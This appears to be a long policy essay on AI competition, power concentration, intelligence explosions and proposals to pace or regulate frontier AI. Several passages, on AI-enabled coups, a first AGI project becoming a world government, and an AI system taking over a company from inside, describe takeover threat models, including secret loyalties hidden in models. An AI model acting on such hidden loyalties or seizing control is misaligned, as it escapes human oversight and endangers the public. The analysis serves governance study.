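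Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how important its structure would be. The more promising proteins attracted more competing teams, which finished faster and produced lower-quality structures. To check whether important proteins were just harder to work on, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to solve many structures and who cared less about publishing first. If difficulty explained the decline, the quality of these groups' structures should have fallen just as much on the important proteins. It fell less, which suggests that the race for credit caused much of the decline.

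The study is a warning for AI because it shows careful professionals cutting corners on their most important projects. A poor protein structure is a less serious problem than an unsafe AI system, though, because another team can improve it later.

Drug companies also race each other, but they can't gain by skipping safety trials. Since 1962, US law has required them to show that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it. A company can still try to run its trials faster than a rival. The law sets a minimum amount of testing without limiting the number of companies, so someone who worries about safety in a competitive industry doesn't have to want a monopoly.

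Regulators can be rushed too. In 1992, Congress set deadlines for the Food and Drug Administration's drug reviews, and approvals then clustered just before the deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, although FDA staff disputed their data. AI regulators would have a harder job than the FDA, because a drug trial has an agreed design and end point, while Anthropic often can't tell whether one of its own models has crossed a danger threshold, even with full access to it.

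### Competition, growth and changing beliefs

Between 2023 and 2026, competition among AI developers intensified, the companies grew much larger, and people inside them learned more about the risks. Any of these could explain the same changes in safety effort. A lab might spend a smaller share of its budget on safety because rivals forced it to hurry, or because its budget grew faster than it could hire safety researchers. It might shorten its safety tests because it feared a competitor, released models more often, or sincerely believed that the last few models were less dangerous than expected.

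Beliefs are especially hard to separate from competition, because each can influence the other. A manager who needs to ship by Friday has a motive to find the risks acceptable. Interviews wouldn't settle whether the deadline influenced the manager's judgment, since the manager may honestly believe they changed their mind because of the evidence.

Following Hill and Stein's method, researchers could compare similar projects that face different amounts of competition. If an AI company consistently spent less time testing models when a close rival was about to launch, while its budgets and safety policies stayed the same, competition would be the likely cause. Researchers could also check whether a surprise release led rivals to shorten tests that were already under way. For either study, they would need the start and end dates of each round of testing and the number of staff and chips involved.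 Companies could publish most of this without revealing how their models work.

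## How fast progress can concentrate control

A developer that is three months ahead of its rivals has made three months of progress that they lack. If AI advanced ten times as fast and the lead stayed at three months, that lead would be worth thirty months of progress at the present pace. Thirty months is roughly the distance from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, to the best models of late 2026. In general:

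gap in capability = lead in time × pace

On the index Raschka used, a developer three months behind the best proprietary model would have trailed by roughly 14 points at the start of September 2026 and by 31 in early December, though a point may not mean the same amount of progress on both dates. This comparison assumes a constant three-month gap, and it is unclear whether a lead would stay the same length while everyone sped up.

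### Leads in time and leads in ideas

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that fast progress could make even a short lead overwhelming. In his view, the strongest country could several times since the Industrial Revolution have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. For example, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years might be just as decisive.

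No country got 30 years ahead in practice, because spies and emigrants carried inventions abroad. Kokotajlo expected leaks to speed up much less than research, since the same people and institutions would be doing the leaking. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union did not have a bomb until four years after the United States.

Kokotajlo then found a mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage, the ability to take over the world). The mistake was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone finds ideas ten times as fast, a follower needs only a tenth of the time to find the ones it is missing.

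Kokotajlo compares two developers that rely only on their own discoveries to identical cars that enter a highway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Shared discoveries are like a strong wind that pushes both cars, which barely changes the distance between them but makes the time gap much shorter.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much sharing matters. Suppose a follower is three months behind the leading developer, and any developer's pace rises tenfold once its AI can do most of its research. Until the follower reaches that point, it gets some fraction of the leader's speedup, perhaps by reading papers or hiring the leader's staff.

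| Share of the speedup that reaches the follower | Final gap (months of progress at the old pace) | Final lead (days) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 91 |
| 10% | 15.8 | 48 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 17 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 10 |
| All | 3 | 9 |

A 10 percent share raises the follower's pace from 1 to 1.9, which cuts the gap almost in half. So a leader would have to keep its methods almost completely secret to turn a three-month lead into a thirty-month gap. But it would only have to keep them secret for three months, and most leaks and publications take longer than that to help a rival.

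### AI that improves AI

A tenfold increase in pace would most likely come from AI doing AI research. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that, unless developers agree to slow down, a century of technological progress in under ten years is more likely than not. Its argument is that human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, while the amount of research AI systems could do grows about 25-fold. Once AI contributes as much as people do, the total grows at close to AI's rate.

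Fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold by the end of that decade, allowing for duplicated work and increasingly hard problems. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold, which would be far more than enough even if slow laboratory experiments wasted most of it. But this calculation depends on AI first matching human researchers across almost all their intellectual work.

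Whether one company would get most of the benefit depends on what the AI improves. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish feedback loops in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. They expect an explosion in software alone to concentrate power in one country or company, which could improve its algorithms on chips it already has. An explosion that also needed better chips and more factories would spread power more widely, because many countries and industries would have to take part.

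*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives roughly even odds that software feedback alone would keep accelerating progress. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback is still too weak to sustain an acceleration but is getting stronger. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that this was happening across the industry. If so, followers are getting the speedup at nearly the same time as the leader, and a lead grows least under those conditions.

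### The cost of keeping up

In an August post on X, Amodei argued that AI is "structurally" a technology that concentrates power, for reasons that have nothing to do with regulation. His main reason is the scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably as developers use more computing power. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) presents this as a concession, since Amodei was answering people who blame regulation for concentrated power. Although his view is convenient for someone who wants more regulation, the five American developers did get where they are with very little of it.

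Scaling laws favor large companies however fast AI advances, because most organizations can't afford a training run that costs billions of dollars. Faster progress makes entry even harder. Suppose the cost of a competitive model triples every year, and a newcomer needs two years to raise money and build a data center. The newcomer has to plan for a model that costs 9 times as much as today's. If the cost triples every six months, the model will cost 81 times as much.

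A leader can also keep its best systems for its own use. Kokotajlo imagined the leading companies "going quiet" early in a takeoff, using public research while hoarding their own. OpenAI could have roughly doubled its computing power for research by closing its products in 2025. Under the square root rule, this would have made its research about 41 percent faster, at the cost of nearly all its revenue. Kokotajlo thought investors would accept several years of losses, but that was before AI companies had tens of billions of dollars in sales to lose. A company is more likely to sell a slightly older model and withhold the newest one for a few months, which costs much less.

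### Replacing the people rulers need

A large gap in capability is not yet control over a country. Anyone who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, and some of them may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could remove this obstacle:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey the leader instead of the law.
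- Someone at a developer could hide a secret loyalty in a model that the government or army then adopts.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning a coup.

Only exclusive access requires a lead over other developers. The other two could happen with slow progress and many competing companies, as long as the army bought from one of them. Fast progress makes these two more dangerous mainly by leaving less time to test models for hidden loyalties and to pass laws about automated weapons.

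In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls the combination of the returns to intelligence and the rapid pace of AI "a perfect storm for a surprise seizure of power." An automated drone army might obey an unlawful order that trained people would question. He suggests that a court or legal panel could have an off switch for such weapons, and he wants to ban their use inside the United States. Both ideas depend on legislators acting before the weapons exist.

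Institutions don't speed up just because technology does. At ten times the present pace, a four-year presidential term would span forty years' worth of technical change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical in which the last century happened ten times as fast and the Cuban missile crisis lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

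### The first project as a world government

The most extreme outcome appears in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note that its author calls work in progress. It describes how the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone having planned it:

1. The project works out how to make AGI do what its developers want.
2. It has to decide whom the AGI will obey, and the obvious choice is its own governing board.
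3. AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, which lets the project automate the economy, disarm other countries' forces and stop anyone else from building a rival.
4. The project can still give power away, for example by publishing the model, but nobody can make it do so.

The third step requires an intelligence explosion that is fast, lasts a long time and happens mostly inside the project. Forethought claims only that nobody can rule this out, not that it is likely. If the project depended on outside chip factories, the countries with those factories could demand access to the model in return for chips.

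Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its government has an army, can watch what the company is doing and can take it over. Fast progress could then concentrate control in a state, even if a company had built the AGI. Kokotajlo worries that a company, or an AI system that has taken over the company, could instead gain control of the government from inside through lobbying and activism, against which an army is little protection.

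Forethought proposes a project run by a coalition of democratic governments under temporary rules. It argues that moving from one ruler to a government representing a hundred million people increases the number of people represented 100-million-fold, while extending representation to all 8 billion people increases it only another 80-fold. This is a reasonable argument for treating dictatorship as the main outcome to avoid, although it may not reassure people in the excluded countries.

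### Signs of concentration in 2026

At the end of 2025, the five American developers had close to equal shares of their combined computing power, by Epoch AI's median estimates. Two randomly chosen units of that computing power had a 78 percent chance of belonging to different companies, and the maximum for five companies is 80 percent. If fast progress were already concentrating control in one developer, the leader should be pulling away.

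Spending growth suggests that OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in computing power is narrowing. If each company's computing power grew in line with its spending, threefold in a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic, the lead would fall from 46 percent to about 10 percent. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) judged in September that Anthropic, which had just had two profitable quarters in a row, was winning the AI race. If a smaller rival has overtaken OpenAI, OpenAI did not have a runaway lead.

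The group as a whole is harder to judge. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic rose sharply in 2026, but without comparable figures for other developers, we can't tell whether their market share grew. Angelo cites an estimate that the AI boom added $550 billion to the wealth of American technology billionaires in 2025. That money can buy political influence, but the estimate is weak evidence of how many developers can build frontier AI.

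Followers have also kept up, and the lag between open-weight models and the best models shows no obvious trend. However, a constant lag is less reassuring when progress accelerates, because the same delay then means a larger gap in capability. How much the gap matters depends on the use. A doctor with a cheap model that reads scans well loses nothing if a better one exists elsewhere, and models of a given capability can get cheaper quickly. The price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell about 500-fold in under three years, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. But a country defending itself against cyberattacks is at a serious disadvantage if the attacker has the better model.

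Slow progress can entrench large companies too. If the frontier stopped moving, a follower three months behind would catch up in about three months. Developers would then compete on price, reputation and access to customers, where an established company usually has the advantage. Newcomers often get their chance when technology changes, as they did when disk drives became smaller. Caution can have a similar effect. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously, but warns in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) that restricting access for safety's sake lets a handful of companies decide who can work at the frontier.

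### Speeding up now to slow down later

Some people who want a slow takeoff still want a careful developer to move fast now. A bigger lead would let that developer pause at the most dangerous point without losing first place.

Suppose the leader will reach that point in 24 months and its rival in 27. The leader can then pause for 3 months before the rival arrives. Now let the leader speed up by 25 percent:

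| Rival's response | Leader arrives (months) | Rival arrives (months) | Time for a pause (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody speeds up | 24 | 27 | 3 |
| Rival stays at its old pace | 19.2 | 27 | 7.8 |
| Rival speeds up by 12.5% | 19.2 | 24 | 4.8 |
| Rival speeds up by 25% | 19.2 | 21.6 | 2.4 |

Even if the rival doesn't respond, it still arrives after 27 months, so the world gets no extra time. The leader has only moved some of those months to the end, when it has more advanced models to study. That may be worthwhile. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, and compares safety research on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But any response from the rival shortens the 27 months, and a full response also leaves less time for a pause.

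A leader's success gives rivals good reasons to respond, because it attracts investors to the whole industry and shows competitors which methods work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that a company has more influence on safety when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission.

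The leading company may also decide not to pause. By then it will have investors who paid for the lead, and perhaps a stock market listing, which Anthropic was preparing when Amodei called for pacing. It can always find a reason to wait for a slightly larger lead. Karpf accepts much of Amodei's case against an unrestrained race but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under the leading company. Anthropic's policy commits it to delaying a dangerous model when it has a clear lead, but the company itself judges whether the lead is clear.

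A pause also lasts only until the rival catches up, unless the leader can stop the rival. Kokotajlo hoped that a project with a decisive advantage might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AGI projects instead of taking over the world. That project would still decide what everyone else could build, so a person who wanted slow progress to prevent a monopoly would have helped to create one.

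## Whether slowing AI requires concentrating control

A government could impose a pause without waiting for one company to win the race, but an authority strong enough to enforce it might itself be dangerous, because it would hold the power to stop AI. The rules might also cost so much to follow that only large companies survived, which would concentrate the power to build AI.

### The enforcement argument

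The case that a slowdown needs a powerful authority goes roughly like this:

1. Frontier AI needs a great many chips, so whoever enforces a limit must know where the chips are and what they are doing.
2. The enforcer must be able to stop anyone who breaks the limit.
3. It can allow few exceptions, because a single developer that keeps racing could defeat the purpose.
4. Chips are useful for almost everything, so whoever controls them gains power over far more than AI research.
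5. An authority with that much power could make itself permanent, especially where democracy is already weakening.

People can accept this argument and still think AI might cause a catastrophe. They think permanent dictatorship would be a catastrophe too, so delaying AI's benefits isn't the only downside of a strict pause. Suppose a limit lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 20 to 10 percent but adds 4 percentage points to the chance of permanent dictatorship. The limit is then worthwhile only if the dictatorship would be less than 2.5 times as bad as the AI catastrophe. Someone who expects a dictatorship to involve vast suffering might well think it would be worse than that.

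The argument is about severe controls. It doesn't rule out milder ones, such as requiring cloud companies to know who their customers are.

### Watching companies instead of chips

A limit inside one country may not require anyone to track chips. The AI Futures Project suggests that the US government could require frontier developers to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for published safety research. Auditors with the same access as employees would check compliance, though interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh. This would be closer to bank supervision than to a national register of chips, because there would be only five developers to watch.

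An international agreement needs more monitoring, because governments can hide data centers from each other, and the group's own Plan A relies on chip tracking. A limit that stays in place for many years also needs more monitoring. If the computing power required for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needed all of SpaceXAI's 600,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 2,500 five years later. To enforce a fixed ceiling, the authority would have to monitor smaller and smaller data centers, eventually including those of ordinary businesses. A ceiling that rises over time avoids much of this added monitoring, so the enforcement argument is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a slowdown.

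### The power governments already have

Governments can already stop some frontier models, as the US government did with Fable 5 in June. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that the episode helped prompt the British government to study how losing access to American models would affect Britain's economy and security. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already order companies to pace development, with almost no preparation.

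A pacing law might therefore limit this power more than expand it, by defining when officials may use it and how a company can appeal. But if every new model needed approval, officials would have many more occasions to use it. An administration in a dispute with a developer could delay that developer's application.

The power to stop AI is also narrower than the power to build it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground every airliner in the country, but that doesn't give it an air force. The two powers would be combined if the government exempted its own projects. Kahn mentions an exemption for national security models, and thinks it is probably a bad idea. It would leave the enforcing government with the fastest AI development, which would concentrate control over building AI as well as over stopping it.

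### Why chips are harder to regulate than uranium

Chips are harder than uranium to monitor without invading users' privacy. Supporters of strict chip controls often point out that governments have monitored uranium for decades, but uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can watch a reactor without monitoring the people who use its power. Chips do many kinds of work directly for their users, and there is no known way to detect only the dangerous work while keeping the rest private.

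Limits on a developer's research avoid most of this problem, since they leave customers free to use existing models. Some of it remains because an auditor has to confirm that the chips are serving customers, and a device that monitors a data center's network could expose customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems as auditors and wiping their memories afterwards. That would protect privacy better than a human inspector could, if someone trustworthy had checked the auditing system.

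### Crude rules and discretion

The rules that would reduce danger most precisely are also the easiest for a government to abuse. The AI Futures Project's options differ a good deal in how much they leave to an auditor's judgment:

| Rule | What auditors must decide | Room for favoritism |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% of computing power serves customers | How a company is using its chips | Small, because every company has the same quota |
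| Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Which activities count as AI research | Some, in borderline cases |
| A company may create at most a 1% risk of existential catastrophe a month | How dangerous its systems and plans are | Large, because the estimate is a judgment |

The group prefers the limit on risk if a government can run it well. A company could then move quickly when it had good evidence of safety, and would slow down most near the end of the takeoff period, when extra time is most valuable. But a hostile government could use the same rule to punish a company it disliked, and it would be hard to prove that the assessor was biased. A person who fears abuse of power more than an AI catastrophe should probably choose the cruder quota.

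### What compliance costs did to competition in Europe

Rules can also concentrate control without anyone abusing them. Suppose a rule costs every developer $10 million a year. Anthropic, whose annualized revenue Kahn put at $65 billion in August, would pay about 0.015 percent of its revenue. A startup with $20 million in revenue would pay half of its revenue.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018, gave economists a chance to measure this. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside vendors, such as advertising and analytics services, more than 27,000 popular websites used. A week after the law took effect, the websites used 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors from the European Union (EU). Market concentration among vendors, measured by the sum of squared market shares, rose 17 percent, largely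 because Google and Facebook gained relative to other vendors. The overall changes had faded by the end of the year, but they lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators scrutinized most.

Other studies support the same conclusion. Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente compared companies in 61 countries by how much they sold to Europeans. They found that exposure to the law cut profits by about 8 percent on average and by almost twice that at small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. Rebecca Janssen and three coauthors examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the law drove out about a third of the apps and halved the rate at which new ones appeared.

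This is fairly strong evidence that a broad rule can favor large companies, at least for a while. It is weaker evidence about a rule for frontier AI, because the GDPR covers almost any organization that handles Europeans' personal data, however small. But even a rule that exempted small AI developers might favor large ones. Websites may have kept Google because a large vendor seemed legally safer, and a bank choosing an AI supplier might reason the same way.

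### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the White House AI czar until March 2026 and now a leader of the president's council of science advisers, says Anthropic wants such an advantage. In October 2025 he accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In March he objected that developers would need Washington's permission to release models or sell chips, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative group. By August he was calling the proposed regulator a "DMV for AI," after the American offices that issue driving licenses, and predicting long queues for approval. Sacks wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute," while Sacks himself considers it "too powerful to centralize."

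Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, makes a similar case in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). Anthropic can afford independent tests and a compliance department, but a ten-person startup can't. Miller compares this to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic ones. The comparison also suggests that regulators can keep a demanding safety standard and still give later entrants a cheaper way to meet it. In 1984, Congress let generic manufacturers rely on the original drug's safety trials, and generics rose from about a fifth of American prescriptions to about nine-tenths.

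The companies' behavior doesn't establish what they want. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. Companies that hoped to shut out rivals would do that, but so would companies that wanted to slow down and would lose too much by doing it alone. Asking how a particular rule would affect their competitors is more useful than trying to infer their motives.

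Kahn replies to Sacks that regulated industries can be competitive. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although Kahn accepts that chains find the rules easier to follow. The restaurant comparison favors Kahn's argument, since opening a restaurant doesn't cost billions of dollars. Kahn's other example, car manufacturing, is closer to AI. That industry is somewhat concentrated, but mainly for reasons other than regulation.

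Sacks does have an alternative, in which product liability and market pressure would discipline Anthropic and OpenAI. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the companies to slow down by themselves and stop asking for an antitrust waiver or an approval process. From December 9, 2026, the EU will apply strict liability to standalone software, so a producer can owe damages for a defect even if it was not negligent.

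Liability spreads the power to restrain AI among courts and injured people, so it doesn't require a central authority. In Gan's model, perfect liability more than halves the probability of catastrophe by making each lab take into account all the danger from its own research. Actual liability would achieve much less, because a company can't pay more than it owns and courts might not survive a large enough catastrophe.

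### Exempting smaller developers

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and explain how they follow it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem," The Decoder reported. A smaller developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must still publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents, so Amodei slightly overstated the exemption when he wrote in August that the law completely exempts companies below the revenue threshold.

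Few small companies will do a training run of that size. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $170 million, before salaries and failed experiments.

A threshold ten times lower would reach many more companies. In October, Sacks attacked a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for treating models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In November he pointed out that leading models now use about 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. At the rental price above, 10²⁵ operations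 cost about $17 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. The burden on that startup would also depend on whether the bill has a revenue threshold like California's.

The objection to where the line is set is a good one. Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so this line was at the frontier in 2023. Fixed thresholds become easier to cross every year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) therefore suggested regulating the large companies that build frontier models instead of models above a certain size.

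A revenue threshold can also miss well-funded developers. Safe Superintelligence, a lab that Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the following spring without selling anything. Anthropic (2026) proposes determining which developers are covered by their models' capabilities, with thresholds for both revenue and spending, which would include such a lab.

An exemption can also move the burden onto companies just above its threshold. Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic used the tasks in people's jobs to estimate what American firms spend on complying with regulation. Medium-sized firms, with about 500 employees, spent the largest share of their wages on compliance. In AI, such a firm might be the most promising challenger to the five leaders, so it could make sense to phase duties in as a company grows.

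### Letting followers catch up

Amodei goes further and says pacing should help challengers, because Anthropic would limit only the most capable models. Suppose a developer is three months behind the leader, and a limit halves the leader's pace. If the developer keeps its old pace, it catches up in six months. The same limit then applies to both, and one more company is at the frontier.

If the leader stops, followers that learn from it may need longer than the length of its lead to catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much of China's progress comes from imitating American models and using American algorithms.

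The leaders might still profit from the limit at first. They could spend less on research and use the spare chips to serve customers, without worrying that another leader would pull ahead. Sacks calls companies that coordinate a slowdown a "cartel," but this limit would let in the newcomers that a cartel usually tries to keep out.

Open-weight developers could lose some of that advantage as they approach the limit. Amodei supports testing their models at that point. Since nobody can withdraw published weights, a cautious tester would have good reason to demand more evidence than for a model its developer can switch off.

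### Whether institutions can spread power

Amodei was replying to the investor Gavin Baker, who had said on a podcast that Amodei reportedly expected Anthropic to become perhaps the only private company in the world. An Anthropic spokesperson called the claim "complete and utter nonsense," according to Kahn. Amodei rejected the idea that people must choose between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely. He argued that fair institutions can themselves spread power, just as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does, and that at their best they "vest power in ideas rather than people."

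He called the analogy crude, but it helps because particular features restrain courts. Judges publish their reasons, losing parties can appeal, and neither side pays the judge. An official who blocks a model on secret evidence, with no appeal, has much more personal power than a judge. Amodei himself warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power."

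Deciding who sets the limit involves a similar tradeoff. If Congress writes the limit into law, one administration can't easily change it to help a friendly company, but it may be obsolete within a year or two. An agency can keep the limit up to date but can also manipulate it. One compromise is for Congress to set a formula, such as a fraction of the largest training run so far, and for the agency to do the measuring.

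### Who pays the auditor

Karpf objects to Amodei's plan for almost the opposite reason to Sacks. He fears that the industry will end up regulating itself. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, as supervisors do in some banks, and Anthropic has volunteered to take part. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so evaluators earning a fifth of that would soon apply to work there. If Anthropic's own funders matched its salaries, the evaluators would hardly be independent. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

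Sacks has also questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator that Amodei names, so people can distrust the auditors whether they want more regulation or less.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are paid can make their reports more accurate. Esther Duflo and three colleagues studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less. AI developers could pay into a similar fund, although far fewer people can evaluate a frontier model than can measure industrial pollution.

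Honest auditors also need someone to act on their findings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's proposal doesn't let the evaluator block a release, while Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse one. The power to block a release makes audits more effective and a company's ability to appeal more important.

### Limits that expire

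An expiry date can keep emergency powers from becoming permanent, but legislators often renew them. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks, were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made fourteen permanent. One of the two it kept temporary let the government obtain business records, and the government used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When that provision came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection, and in 2020 it let the provision lapse.

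Letting a limit on AI expire suddenly is risky because companies might stockpile chips they couldn't use for research during the slowdown, then use them all at once when it ended. The AI Futures Project warns that this could cause a very fast takeoff after an international agreement collapsed. A limit that loosened in steps would reduce that danger, and Congress could still require a new vote to keep it in force.

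## Proposals to slow AI and the control they imply

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to slow AI down together. To address the problem of stockpiled chips, the plan lets each country destroy the data centers the other has built since the agreement began if the agreement collapses. This would give the two governments a great deal of power to stop AI, but the plan would also spread the ability to build it by letting many more companies reach the frontier.

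Other proposals for slowing AI would distribute control very differently. One would leave a single frontier developer worldwide, and another relies on no central authority.

### How Plan A would work

The scenario is a year-by-year story in which the American government makes good decisions and other countries follow their own interests. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) arrives in 2040, ten years later than it otherwise would have.

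The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*:

1. The two governments tell chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to check.
2. They trace existing chips, most of which sit in data centers too large to hide, and follow the rest through sales records. The group estimates that this would find 98.5 percent of them.
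3. The chips go to licensed data centers, where each country's auditors can see what the other's chips are doing.
4. Existing companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek train models there, below a ceiling on capability. Both governments raise the ceiling at the same time and at the same rate.
5. In the mid-2030s they hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts, and put those systems to work on making more advanced AI safe.

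Frontier developers must also publish their research, but customers' conversations stay private. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, expects the first monitoring hardware to cost less than $10 billion and later hardware to add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

This slowdown would still feel fast to the people living through it. In the story, the economy grows by about 85 percent in a single year in the early 2030s. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and a dividend from AI production supports everyone else.

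The group doesn't want to go much slower, partly because agreements lapse. Alexander cites New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which expired in 2026. A long delay would also give a secret project more time to catch up using any chips the inspectors had missed.

### Many builders and two governments

Kokotajlo wants to "let other companies and countries catch up to the frontier," and thinks this would follow from the rest of the plan. The ceiling would keep the leaders from pulling away, and followers could read what the leaders discover. Anyone in the world could use the resulting models. But a newcomer would need a license to buy chips, so the governments would decide which newcomers could reach the frontier.

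Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies and checks on the other's, with no global regulator. But both governments have to agree before the ceiling rises, so either can hold back frontier AI for the whole world. Other countries would get access to the models and a share of the wealth, but Alexander describes these countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers."

The two governments would also regulate much more than AI research. If the American and Chinese economies started at the same size and grew by 150 and 100 percent a year, respectively, the American economy would be about nine times as large as the Chinese one after ten years. That gap could start another arms race, so Plan A limits growth to one doubling a year and confines AI-driven growth to special zones that all sides monitor. These limits are a good example for people who fear that control over chips would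 become control over everything else.

Control changes again around 2040, when governments give AI systems the final say over things like nuclear weapons. They do so once researchers are very sure that the systems reliably do what they should. Presidents and party leaders still set policy, but an AI system could refuse to help with a coup. Giving AI systems this power would place a valuable check on the two governments, but it might be an irreversible mistake if the researchers were wrong.

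Before then, a president could still abuse the licensing system at home. *Plan A* suggests further work on reforming American government, from easier hiring of technical experts to constitutional amendments.

### Hidden chips and published research

The 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors miss would become more dangerous as training methods improved. Chinese companies owned roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 1.5 percent would be about 9,000. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the missed chips would need more than ten years to reach a takeoff.

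That leaves room for only slow improvement in methods. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, 9,000 chips could do within four years what took 600,000 at the start. Reaching that point would take ten years if the requirement fell by only about a third a year.

Publishing research makes this problem worse, because the people running a secret project can read it too. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought open research would probably lead somebody to discover an algorithm so efficient that dangerous AI could run on modest hardware. The reader wanted to make it a serious crime to share advanced AI research outside a group with security clearances, and to station Chinese officials in American labs and Americans in Chinese ones.

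Kokotajlo replied that such limits on speech would probably make the public worse at judging the risks, though he was open to them if governments were willing and could limit the harm. Another reader pointed out that the limits would leave an efficient algorithm with the American and Chinese governments, both of which could probably run it in secret. The stricter version might slow research more, but it would limit knowledge of frontier AI to fewer people.

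Publication could itself slow research, since companies earn less from discoveries they have to share. The scenario also includes other measures to slow improvements in algorithms. One contributor to it would rather restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, and thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years. That would leave fewer chips to stockpile, but it would also favor whoever already has them.

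### Whether the agreement would last

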